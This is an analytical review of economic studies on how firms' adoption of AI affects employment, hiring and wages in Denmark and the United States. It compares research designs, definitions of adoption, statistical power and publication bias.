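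Two teams have studied employment at Danish firms that adopted AI. Both use employment data from the same government register, which records jobs and pay every month. One team finds no effect at workplaces that adopted AI, while the other finds that employment at small adopters has fallen well below its earlier growth path.

### Two Danish studies

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, including software developers, office clerks, marketing professionals and teachers. In late 2024, about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces reported whether they used chatbots at work and whether their employer encouraged it.

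Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar people who had no such encouragement and didn't use chatbots. But they already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, the earnings and hours of users and non-users have changed by about the same amount, and Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects above 2%. They find no effect even among people who use chatbots daily or report saving more than an hour a day. Most users spend the time they save on other tasks.

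In their employment results, the two economists count a workplace as an adopter if it encourages chatbot use, as 43% do. Total hours changed no differently at adopters than elsewhere, again to within 2%. Early-career jobs have also declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, so they checked whether adopters were responsible. The early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, from a base of about 8%. Their estimates rule out that adoption lowered the share at adopters by more than a third of a point. Even a fall that large at all 43% of workplaces would explain only 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline.

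In *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler of Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, use an official survey that asks firms whether they use AI. They compare firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no use. For each firm, they extend the employment trend from 2021 and 2022 forward and measure how far its later employment departs from that trend.

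Relative to non-adopters, firms that adopted AI were 6% below their own path after two years and 11% below it by late 2025. The whole gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent staff, which were about 15% below their path. Larger adopters stayed on their path but moved jobs from occupations exposed to AI to others.

The decline came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. At adopters, the number of staff with under two years' service was about 24% below trend. Employment in exposed occupations was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the fall was sharper among young graduates. Wages did not respond to adoption.

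### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies agree that adoption has not changed wages. They conflict over employment, and this table compares how they measure it.

| | Worker survey (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Firm survey (central bank) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter | Workplace that encourages chatbot use, according to its staff | Firm that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Workplaces that do not encourage it | Firms that report no AI use |
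| Sample | Workplaces with staff in 11 exposed occupations | Firms across industries |
| Expected path without AI | Same change as in the comparison group | The firm's own trend from 2021–2022 |
| End of data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Effect on employment | None larger than 2% | −6% after two years, −11% by late 2025 |

The end date explains only part of the gap. The firm study already showed a shortfall of about 6% at the end of 2024, when the worker study's data end. The extra year of data can explain how 6% became 11%, but not why the worker study rules out anything above 2%.

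The definition of adoption could explain much of the rest. Even where the employer neither encourages chatbot use nor provides software or training, 41% of workers have used chatbots at work. The figure is 76% where the employer only encourages use, and 93% where it also provides software and training. The worker study therefore compares workplaces whose rates of use differ by roughly 35 to 52 percentage points. If the effect on employment were proportional to use, a 6% effect of full adoption would appear as only 2% to 3%. The firm study has a milder version of the same problem because some staff at firms that report no AI use probably use chatbots anyway.

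Firm size could have a similar effect. By late 2025, small adopters were 15% below their path, compared with an average of 11%. If the ratio was the same at the end of 2024, small adopters would have been about 8% below then, and larger adopters would have shown no change. The average effect would then be under 2% in any sample where small firms had less than a quarter of the weight. Humlum and Vestergaard's sample includes teachers and other public employees, so small private firms may have less weight in it. Splitting their workplaces by firm size would test this explanation.

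As with robot adopters, slower growth after adoption counts as a loss only if the earlier growth would have continued. The central bank's estimate relies on a trend from only two years of recovery from the pandemic. If small adopters had grown unusually fast in those years, their growth would probably have slowed without AI, and the gap would have widened steadily, as it did. The close match between adopters and non-adopters before 2023 does little to rule this out, because the researchers fitted each firm's trend to those same years. The concentration of losses in exposed occupations is better evidence for an effect of AI, since a general slowdown at fast-growing firms would not obviously hit those jobs more than three times as hard.

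In the main estimates of their worker study, Humlum and Vestergaard fit a separate trend for adopters over the whole period, so the trend can absorb part of an effect that grows gradually. Their month-by-month estimates for individual earnings do not include this trend and still rule out changes above 3%.

The size of the central bank's estimate also depends on its method. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a June presentation of the study, covered about 4,000 firms and reported a fall of 8% over two years. The fall grew to about 14% when the researchers reweighted non-adopters to resemble adopters in size, pay and hours. They found a similar pattern when they gave larger firms more weight, which is hard to reconcile with their September finding that larger adopters stayed on their path.

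The evidence supports a slowdown in hiring at small Danish firms that adopted AI early, but the 11% estimate of AI's contribution is fragile. The two results could differ only because of timing, definition and firm size, in which case both could be right for the firms they cover.

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied a wider set of European firms and found no harm to employment at those that adopted AI. Labour productivity at these firms rose by 4%, with the gains concentrated in medium and large firms.

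### Opposite results for American beginners

Two studies of entry-level jobs in the United States reach opposite conclusions, even though both use workforce records that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so. These adopters are fewer than 4% of the firms but have 16% of the jobs.

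Junior employment at adopters followed the same trend as at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9% relative to the others over six quarters, mainly because adopters hired fewer people. Senior employment showed no such break. The estimate is about the same when Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, so a slump at the whole firm cannot explain it. There is also direct evidence of displacement within junior jobs, since they find that tasks AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs but not in those for senior ones.

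Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, use payment data to identify firms that adopt AI. The data come from Ramp, whose cards and software businesses use to pay bills and manage spending. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI. Of the 21,559 firms in the study, 5,633 adopted AI.

Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the one-third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee was on average 10.2% higher than at similar firms that adopted later, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The other two-thirds of adopters showed no significant change in employment. The average gain is about 2.5% if every adopter counts equally.

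The two studies may disagree because they cover different kinds of firms. The heavy spenders in the Ramp data averaged 27 employees before adopting, and many adopters were start-ups with venture capital. The lighter spenders averaged 193 employees, and the entry-level share of their workforce fell by about half a percentage point. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose adopters were also larger than average, also found a fall, though a much larger one. In Denmark, however, the smaller adopters hired less, so firm size alone cannot reconcile all the results.

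Ramp has a commercial interest in the findings because it handles the AI payments that the study measures and gains publicity from the data. Two of the three economists work at Ramp and the third works at Revelio. The paper warns that adopters were already growing faster than other firms, but Kharazian (2026) announced it under the headline *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, which the evidence cannot support. He also advised business owners who had seen no gains from AI to "keep at it". The estimates may still be right, but outsiders cannot easily check them without access to the company's records.

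*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), another study with Ramp data, found that AI does replace some labour. It examined firms that hired freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT was released. More than half of the firms that used these marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The firms that had relied most on freelancers cut this spending the most and increased their AI spending the most.

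Stevens estimates that the firms most reliant on freelancers spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work, while the next most reliant group spent an extra $0.30. These figures leave out the cost of staff who run the AI. They also don't show that AI replaced all of the work, since some firms may have hired employees to do it or finished their projects. The most reliant firms' marketplace spending had also been significantly higher at the end of 2021, so some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT.

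Even so, the result shows a gap in the other studies, because payroll registers do not count freelancers. A firm could keep all its employees while replacing its outside writers and programmers with AI.

### Growing firms adopt AI

Firms that adopt AI, like firms that adopt robots, differ from other firms before they adopt it. In the year before adoption, the median adopter in the Ramp data grew by 6%, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted. Venture capital backed 34% of adopters but fewer than 10% of the others.

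Kharazian and colleagues therefore compare early adopters with firms that adopt later. Before adoption, headcount in the two groups moved closely together overall. Among heavy spenders, however, it differed significantly in 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months they tested, so the comparison is less reliable for the group that produced the gain.

It is also hard to credit a gain this large to AI alone. A firm with 27 employees that spends $34 per employee each month, the average for heavy spenders at the start, pays about $11,000 a year for AI. A 10% rise in headcount means almost three more employees, who would cost over $300,000 a year at these firms' average salary. After 18 months the estimated gain is 32%, or more than eight employees. AI might help a small company grow this much, but a new round of investment would lead it to buy software and hire people at the same time. The gains are statistically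 significant only in the information sector, which includes many software companies.

Ramp's economists rank firms by their AI spending in the first three months divided by headcount before adoption, which could add to the problem. A company about to expand may buy AI subscriptions for its new recruits, which raises its spending per existing employee. Some firms may therefore be in the top group because they were about to grow.

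In Denmark, selection could produce the opposite error. The central bank's study compares a firm with its own earlier path, so a start-up whose rapid growth slows would fall below that path. It could still grow faster than the later adopters that Ramp's economists use for comparison. Bonin and colleagues make no causal claim, noting that a firm's overall strategy probably determines both its use of AI and its hiring. For example, an owner who wants to keep the company small may use AI to avoid recruiting.

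Differences between firms that adopt AI and firms that do not are less of a problem for Humlum and Vestergaard, who compare workplaces that encourage chatbot use with workplaces that don't. Within an occupation, a firm's observable characteristics explain only 1.3% of the variation in whether it encourages chatbots, so the two groups are similar in those characteristics. The drawback is a smaller difference in actual chatbot use between the groups.

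Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors, which rules out many other explanations, and they find no sign that junior employment at adopting firms responds differently to interest rates. But the comparison cannot rule out an explanation specific to juniors at those firms. For example, adopters might have hired too many graduates during the pandemic.

### Who counts as an adopter

Estimates of the share of American firms that use AI range from under 4% to 78%, depending on the measure. Hosseini and Lichtinger got the low figure by counting firms that had advertised for AI specialists by March 2025. In official surveys between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses reported using AI. The high figure comes from a survey of executives in November 2025.

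A narrow definition of adoption puts many firms that use AI in the comparison group, which shrinks the gap between the groups. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that missing these firms probably makes their estimate too small. They repeated the analysis after adding to the adopters any firms whose employees' profiles describe similar AI work, and their main result held.

A broad definition of adoption groups firms that occasionally use a chatbot with firms that have rebuilt their operations around AI. In Ramp's data, the lighter spenders initially paid less than $3 per employee a month, and unsurprisingly their employment barely changed. About half of the adopters in the central bank's study reported that AI had not yet been profitable.

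Asking firms about the effect avoids the need for a comparison group. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) report that 83% of American firms using AI saw no change in their number of workers as a result, while 10% expanded and 6% cut staff. The Census Bureau survey behind these figures may not fully capture the effects of recent chatbots, and managers may overlook workers they would have hired without AI.

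Chequer and colleagues linked firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022 to tax records. On average, wages of the most exposed workers grew 2% to 3% more than those of colleagues at the same firm. But at shrinking firms that had adopted AI, exposed workers did about 6% to 7% worse.

### Hiring cuts before automation

Junior employment at the AI-adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have automated much work. The two economists suggest that firms stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over soon. A firm that expects to need fewer people in two years can avoid the cost of later dismissals by hiring fewer now.

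If so, the early losses reflect expectations about AI more than its actual abilities, and could be temporary if firms expected too much. Hosseini and Lichtinger cannot test this directly with their data, but one of their results suggests that anticipation does not fully explain the losses. When they date adoption by each firm's first advertisement for an AI specialist, junior employment shows no significant difference in the two years before it. The decline starts about two quarters after the advertisement and reaches 8% after two years. Anticipation alone would probably have caused some decline before the advertisement.

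Anticipation could also explain why Humlum and Vestergaard find that early-career jobs declined in Denmark, but not notably more at adopters than at other firms. If all employers in an occupation expect AI to do beginners' work, they may all hire fewer beginners, whether or not they encourage their workers to use chatbots. Comparing the two groups would then show no difference, even if AI caused the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility, along with changes in the wider economy. Their result is strong evidence that employers who encouraged chatbots had not driven the decline by the end of 2024, but it does not rule out AI as a cause.

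### Effects on firms without AI

Workers whom adopters do not hire may find jobs at other firms, which widens the gap between the two groups of firms without reducing total employment. In Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, suggests that this happened in Denmark, where the bank found no clear effect on total employment. The small adopters also employ too few people for their losses to show up clearly in national figures.

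The American gains may likewise come partly from taking business from firms that use less AI. This is the main reason the claim that AI "isn't killing jobs" does not follow from Ramp's data.

Humlum and Vestergaard try to estimate the missing intercept in several ways. They use a model in which adopters affect other firms only if adopters' own employment or pay changes. Neither changed, so the model implies that effects on other firms are negligible. The model does not cover firms that cut hiring in anticipation. They also find that the 11 exposed occupations kept a stable 20% of the country's total hours and earnings. This suggests that overall employment in these occupations held up, but it could miss losses among beginners. If early-career workers have 8% of the hours in these occupations, losing a tenth of those hours would lower the 20% share only to about 19.8%.

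Bonin and colleagues compare industries and find that employment fell in those more exposed to AI, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the link between exposure and decline. The rest arises because exposed industries have more shrinking firms in general, including firms that do not use AI. Lost customers or anticipation of AI could explain some of that, but so could an ordinary slump in those industries.

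### Running out of non-users

As AI spreads, non-users become too few and too unusual to serve as a comparison group. In a survey by Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, the share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The bank's podcast episode *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) gives the share as 59%. Bonin and colleagues think that by 2025 the remaining non-users were no longer a credible comparison for new adopters.

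Firms may go without AI because their work doesn't suit it, they lack money, or they are in decline. If declining firms are overrepresented among non-adopters, adopters will look successful even if AI has no effect. In the Ramp data, employment at adopters that spent less on AI seems to rise by 6.5% when researchers compare them with firms that never adopted it, but shows no gain when they compare them with later adopters. The 6.5% gain is not credible, because the lighter spenders' employment already differed significantly from that of never-adopters in all 11 months tested before adoption.

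Using later adopters as the comparison group solves this problem only temporarily, because firms leave the group when they start using AI. Long-run estimates therefore depend on fewer and fewer firms, and once every firm has adopted AI, none are left for comparison. Ramp's estimated gain for heavy spenders reaches 57% after two years, but it is much less precise than the estimates for earlier months.

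The central bank avoids relying on new adopters by following the firms that started in 2023, when most other firms had not. But the longer it follows them, the further it has to extend a trend based on just two years. Other European countries may not be able to copy the design, because Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, dropped its questions on AI in 2022. Denmark kept asking them, so it is the only country where researchers can use this survey to tell which firms first adopted AI in 2023.

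## What a finding of no effect can rule out

Most American studies that find no effect of AI on jobs rely on household surveys. Such a finding is good evidence that any effect was small only if the confidence interval is narrow, because a wide interval can include both zero and large effects. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study has a narrow interval, which excludes changes in hours of more than 2%.

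### The smallest effect a survey would usually find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. By convention, this means an 80% chance of getting an estimate that is significant at the 5% level. The chance of finding a true effect is called statistical power.

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, chance would push about half of all estimates below the threshold. For 80% of them to clear it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

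minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

Suppose a survey compares unemployment in exposed and other occupations, before and after ChatGPT, with 1,000 different people in each of the four groups. If about 6% are unemployed, the standard error of each group's rate is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or 0.75 percentage points. A difference-in-differences estimate combines all four rates, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.75²), or 1.5 points. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 4.2 points. Unemployment in exposed occupations would have to rise from 6% to above 10%, with no change elsewhere, for this survey to usually detect the difference.

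| True rise in unemployment | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% |
| 2 points | 27% |
| 3 points | 51% |
| 4.2 points | 80% |
| 6 points | 98% |

Larger samples improve precision only slowly, because quadrupling the number of people halves the standard error. A study would need almost 18,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point rise.

Power also determines how much a null result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose an economist thinks it equally likely that AI raised unemployment in exposed occupations by 2 points and that it had no effect. The survey above would find no significant effect 95% of the time if AI did nothing, and 73% of the time if it caused the 2-point rise. A null result should therefore raise the economist's probability of no effect from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.73), or 57%. If the survey had 80% power to detect a 2-point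 rise, the same result should raise it to 83%.

### Layoffs, vacancies and slower job finding

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports the standard errors needed to judge its null result. It compares 85 occupation groups before and after ChatGPT's release, using online job postings and the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly U.S. household survey. It uses the Eloundou ratings to predict what share of each group's workers use generative AI. The table shows the change associated with a 10-point difference in that share.

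| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −2.7% | 2.7 | −8% to +3% |
| Employed people who become unemployed each month | +0.14 points | 0.12 | −0.10 to +0.37 points |
| Employed people who leave the labour force each month | +0.03 points | 0.07 | −0.11 to +0.17 points |

The intervals estimated by Hartley and colleagues exclude a collapse in exposed occupations but leave room for serious losses, although the researchers conclude that they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. About 1.1% of employed people normally become unemployed each month, so an extra 0.37 percentage points would be an increase of a third. Over a year, roughly 4 more workers in every 100 would become unemployed. The limits are twice as wide for a comparison between occupations whose predicted use differs by 20 points.

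The comparison with workers' fears is weaker still. In the same team's survey, workers on average put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. But the economists first asked all workers this question, including those who don't use AI, in March 2026, and their layoff data end in 2025. The paper leaves open whether the workers are right, because past layoffs cannot show that a forecast for 2026 to 2028 is wrong.

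In one of the study's checks, which replaces the Eloundou ratings with Anthropic's exposure score, job postings fall by a statistically significant 11% for each 10 points of predicted use. Hartley and colleagues distrust this estimate because Anthropic's score reflects actual use, and firms already under pressure to cut labour costs may turn to AI more. That concern is reasonable, but the null result for vacancies still depends on the choice of score.

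Studies of layoffs will also miss an effect if firms adjust by hiring less. In the Cleveland Fed commentary *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations have not been losing their jobs any faster, but those out of work take longer to find new ones. Both studies can therefore be right, and slower job finding fits the drop in hiring in the ADP payroll records.

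### Unemployment by exposure group

EIG found in CPS data that between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. A simple difference-in-differences would suggest that exposure to AI lowered workers' unemployment rate by 0.64 points. More likely, something else hurt the less exposed group, whose members have less education and lower pay. That could also have hidden job losses caused by AI in the more exposed group.

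These figures use the exposure score by Felten and colleagues. With two of EIG's four alternative scores, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed fifth of workers than among everyone else, by about 0.2 percentage points with the Eloundou ratings and 0.3 points with a score by Eisfeldt and colleagues. EIG calls these differences "really quite small", which is fair for the country as a whole, but 0.3 points in a group of 30 million workers is 90,000 people.

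The CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so the comparison leaves out anyone who has never worked. EIG considers this omission negligible because such people make up less than 1% of workers aged 22 to 27. But the differences at issue are also fractions of a percentage point, and AI is most likely to have affected young people who cannot get a first job.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to explain the weak job market because unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so the shared rise is good evidence that something besides AI is raising unemployment. But AI could still have added to the rise among graduates. Judging that would require knowing how much more unemployment rose for graduates than for non-graduates,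 and how precise the estimate of that difference is.

### Small groups in national surveys

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how workers are distributed across occupations. Its first analysis found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). A later report, quoted by Fortune (2026), describes "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

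The Yale results are strong evidence against a general upheaval but weak evidence about beginners, because a large fall in a small group barely changes an economy-wide measure. Suppose young people in exposed occupations make up 3% of all workers and their number falls by 19%, as in the payroll comparison. Even if all of that 19% moved to other occupations, fewer than 0.6% of the country's workers would have changed occupation. If employers replaced them with older people in the same occupations, the occupational mix would not change at all.

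In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) describes how this distinction changed his mind. His work with the CPS had found little effect on overall employment, and he concludes that this and similar studies show at most small changes in hiring in exposed jobs. He considered the evidence for young workers "at best weak", because the survey includes few people of a given age in a given occupation. After working on the ADP payroll study with Brynjolfsson and Chen, he still thinks the overall effect is small, but now believes AI may have contributed meaningfully to the slowdown in entry-level hiring.

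Fairlie and Wu use the CPS to compare summer 2026 with earlier summers, because any trouble among new graduates should be easiest to see in those months. Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly 2 points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year. A second measure also counts graduates who say they want a job but are not actively looking, which adds nearly another 2 points to the rate. Neither measure rose significantly.

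These are sensible choices, but a sizeable rise could still produce a result that is "not significant". With 1,000 people in each group, as in the example above, the test would miss a 3-point rise about half the time. Pooling three summer months adds less information than it seems to, because the CPS interviews the same people for four months in a row.

The choice of comparison years could also hide part of a gradual effect. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years. If AI had added 0.5 percentage points to graduate unemployment each year from 2023 to 2026, the total effect in 2026 would be 2 points. But the average for 2022 to 2025 would already include 0.75 points, so the comparison would show a rise of only 1.25 points.

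### Payroll records and census data disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their payroll results against the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger Census Bureau survey than the CPS. For the youngest workers, the table shows the difference in employment growth from 2022 to 2024 between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth.

| Sector | ADP payrolls | ACS | 95% confidence interval, ACS |
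|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points | +10.4 to +38.6 |

The overall ACS result is more informative than most of the CPS findings of no effect. Its standard error is about 1.7 points, so a real gap of 5 points would usually have shown up in the survey, and one of 13 points almost certainly would have. Sampling error in the survey therefore cannot explain the mismatch.

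The average also hides two large and opposite differences. In white-collar services, exposed young workers fell far behind in both sources. The two estimates are nearly identical, but that is partly luck, since the ACS interval allows for a gap of 7 to 35 points. In education, health and public administration, exposed young workers pulled well ahead in the ACS but fell slightly behind in the payroll records.

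Brynjolfsson and colleagues examine several explanations:

- **Types of worker.** The payroll sample covers only full-time employees. Restricting the ACS to full-time civilian employees hardly changes its result, which becomes −1.9 points.
- **Survey weights.** The Census Bureau scales its respondents up to population totals, and it revised those totals for 2024 after improving its estimates of migration. A change in the number of workers since 2022 therefore mixes real growth with the revision. If the researchers simply count respondents, the overall gap widens to −4.7 points, and the gap in education, health and public administration shrinks by 13 points.
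- **Types of firm.** Young people whom the mostly large firms in the payroll sample did not hire may have found similar jobs at smaller or newer ones.

The weights account for about 2.5 of the 11 points that separate the two overall estimates. Movement to other firms could account for much of the rest, but testing this would require records from every employer that include age and occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues advise against applying their figures to the whole economy. The ACS is more reliable for the national number of jobs, and it points to a much smaller loss among young workers by 2024 than the payroll sample does. It also supports the finding of a large decline in white-collar services. The payroll gap has since widened to about 20.5 points, but the comparison with the ACS ends too early to show whether the national gap also grew.

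### Which results get published

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish some results than others. In the survey example, an estimate must reach 2.9 points to be significant. If the true rise in unemployment were 1 point and only significant results were published, every published rise would be at least 2.9 times the true one. Studies that found no significant effect would go unpublished, although together they would provide better information.

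Counting published findings does not solve this problem, because a count gives a small, imprecise study the same weight as a large one. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review of 127 studies, 75 of which examine net employment effects, reports that 29% support a positive effect and 18% a negative one. It concludes that technological progress has not reduced employment overall in recent decades. But if AI raised unemployment by 2 points and ten teams each ran the survey above, about seven would report no significant effect, so a count would wrongly favour no effect. Pooling the ten samples would cut the standard error to under 0.5 points and almost certainly reveal the rise. The review also suggests that any publication bias would affect positive and negative results about equally, which is hard to know without the unpublished studies.

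A meta-analysis combines the estimates themselves, giving more weight to precise ones, and can test for publication bias. Without selection, small and large studies of the same effect should report the same result on average. With selection, small studies report larger effects, because only their most extreme estimates reach significance. One common correction fits this line through the published results:

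estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

Here b₁ measures how much estimates grow as standard errors rise, and b₀ is the estimate expected from a perfectly precise study. Suppose three studies with standard errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 estimate employment losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points. The average published loss is 0.4 points, but the fitted line passes through zero, so the corrected effect, b₀, is zero.

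Research on minimum wages shows that such corrections can matter. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which brings together meta-analyses from labour economics, describes one that found severe bias towards reporting job losses. After correcting for it, that meta-analysis found little or no link between minimum wages and employment. Tests for publication bias can also lack power. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) also found signs that selection favours estimates of job losses from minimum wages, but could not reject the hypothesis of no selection.

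Applied to robot studies, these methods would combine estimates of different effects. In the invented economy, where adopters did 16.25 points better than their competitors while the industry shrank, the four results average to a gain of about 3 points, which is not the effect on the adopters, the industry, the region or the country. The correction could also mislead. Firm studies can draw on tens of thousands of firms, whereas regional studies depend on a few industries and have wider true margins of error. Fitting a line through both would attribute the regional losses to selection and move the corrected effect towards the gains at adopting firms, which include business stealing.

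A meta-analysis of robot studies therefore needs to separate regional estimates from firm estimates, and robot counts from import records. How a study measures a variable can by itself change the result. The same synthesis of meta-analyses cites Heimberger, who found that studies of employment protection laws reported a significantly larger rise in unemployment when they measured strictness by surveying managers than when they used the legal provisions.

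Selection can also happen inside a single study, when researchers try several exposure scores and report only the most striking result. With five independent scores and no true effect, at least one would be significant 23% of the time, and two or more about 2% of the time. EIG's two small rises are weaker evidence than that 2% suggests, because the two scores use a similar rubric and so are not independent. EIG did publish the results for all five scores, and Hartley and colleagues reported the score that contradicted their main finding on vacancies. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) expects the cumulative evidence on AI to be more informative than any single study, but that will be true only if other researchers also report every score they try.

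## Designs that could detect displacement early

General-purpose AI is harder to study than industrial robots. Robots went mainly to car plants and a few other kinds of factory, so economists could compare areas that had many robots to areas that had almost none. AI reaches most office occupations at once, which leaves few unaffected groups to compare against. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of surveyed Texas firms used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier.

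AI also changes every few months. A welding robot does much the same work ten years after a factory buys it, but a firm that subscribed to a chatbot in 2023 now has far more capable software. This makes it hard to say when the technology arrived. Most studies count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for economists to detect an effect on recent graduates. A study that takes three years may describe tools that are no longer in use.

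### A gap that shrinks while losses grow

Suppose adopting AI always cuts a firm's employment by 10% and has no effect on other firms. Exposed and other occupations start with the same number of workers, and the table shows what share of each group's workers are employed by adopters.

| Stage | Adoption, exposed jobs | Adoption, other jobs | Gap between the groups | Jobs lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
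| Early | 10% | 2% | 0.8 points | 0.6% |
| Middle | 50% | 20% | 3 points | 3.5% |
| Late | 95% | 85% | 1 point | 9% |

In the middle stage, exposed jobs do 3 points worse than the others, since (0.5 − 0.2) × 10% = 3%. By the late stage the gap has shrunk to 1 point, although total losses have more than doubled. A study that can usually detect only gaps of 2 points or more would find the effect in the middle stage and miss it in the other two. An economist who followed the gap over time might conclude that exposed workers were recovering.

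The United States may already have been near the middle stage at the end of 2025, when 35% to 40% of workers used generative AI at work. Hartley and colleagues estimate that when two groups of occupations differ by half of the exposure scale, the share of workers who use AI is about 27 percentage points higher in the more exposed group. That is close to the 30-point difference in the middle row, so comparisons between occupations may soon become less informative.

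To detect displacement early, a design has to produce results before the comparison group disappears. It should also rule out other causes and measure changes in jobs at firms that don't use AI. The designs below differ greatly in how well they meet each requirement.

### Hiring falls before employment does

Suppose 1,000 people work in an occupation, and each month 2% of them leave and employers hire 20 replacements. Then, because of AI, employers need to hire only 15 a month.

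| Months since the change | Monthly hires | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25% | −0.5% |
| 6 | −25% | −2.9% |
| 12 | −25% | −5.4% |
| 24 | −25% | −9.6% |

Hiring falls by a quarter immediately, but employment takes about a year to fall by 5%. In the first month, the 0.5% drop in employment would be hard to tell from an ordinary fluctuation.

Unemployment can also rise without extra layoffs. In a simple model, the unemployment rate settles at s/(s + f), where s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find work. With s at 1.1% and f at 25%, unemployment settles at 4.2%. If f falls to 22%, it settles at 4.8%.

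Kaymak found slower job finding but no faster job loss in exposed occupations. Ahn and Carollo (2026) reach the same conclusion with an additional measure in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, a Federal Reserve Board study presented at the NBER. They group workers by their occupation's exposure and by how many job advertisements in their industry list AI skills. Since the arrival of large language models, job finding has fallen most among workers who rank high on both, while job loss has changed about equally in all groups. Highly exposed workers have also become more likely to report new activities within the same job, which suggests that firms are reorganising work as well as hiring less.

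*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) compares that decline with past recessions. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points among people who are normally almost always employed, but by only 2 points among people who are unemployed more often. In the Great Recession, the rates fell by 19 and 10 points, respectively. In an ordinary downturn, the second group's rate would therefore have fallen further than it did this time.

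In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), the same economists calculate that workers in highly exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the overall decline in the rate at which people leave unemployment, and less exposed workers for roughly half. They conclude that AI is an important factor but not the dominant one. However, a third is the upper limit for AI's contribution only if AI did not affect less exposed workers. If programmers who can't find work apply for other office jobs, the people who would have got those jobs also search for longer.

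The results also depend on how researchers assign an occupation to someone without a job. Surveys use the person's last job, so in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco instead classify young people by the occupation they enter. Among people aged 20 to 24 entering the labour force, the rate of finding work immediately in the most exposed occupations fell by more than 3 percentage points after November 2023. Job finding among unemployed young people showed no such pattern, so a study that followed only the unemployed would have missed this decline.

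Ahn and Carollo calculate that people without a recorded occupation account for about 0.2 percentage points of the 0.7-point rise in the American unemployment rate between November 2022 and May 2026. Nearly all of these people are new entrants to the labour force. Ahn and Carollo assign them the average scores of similar people with little work history and find that their conclusions hold, but this method cannot show which jobs the entrants tried to get.

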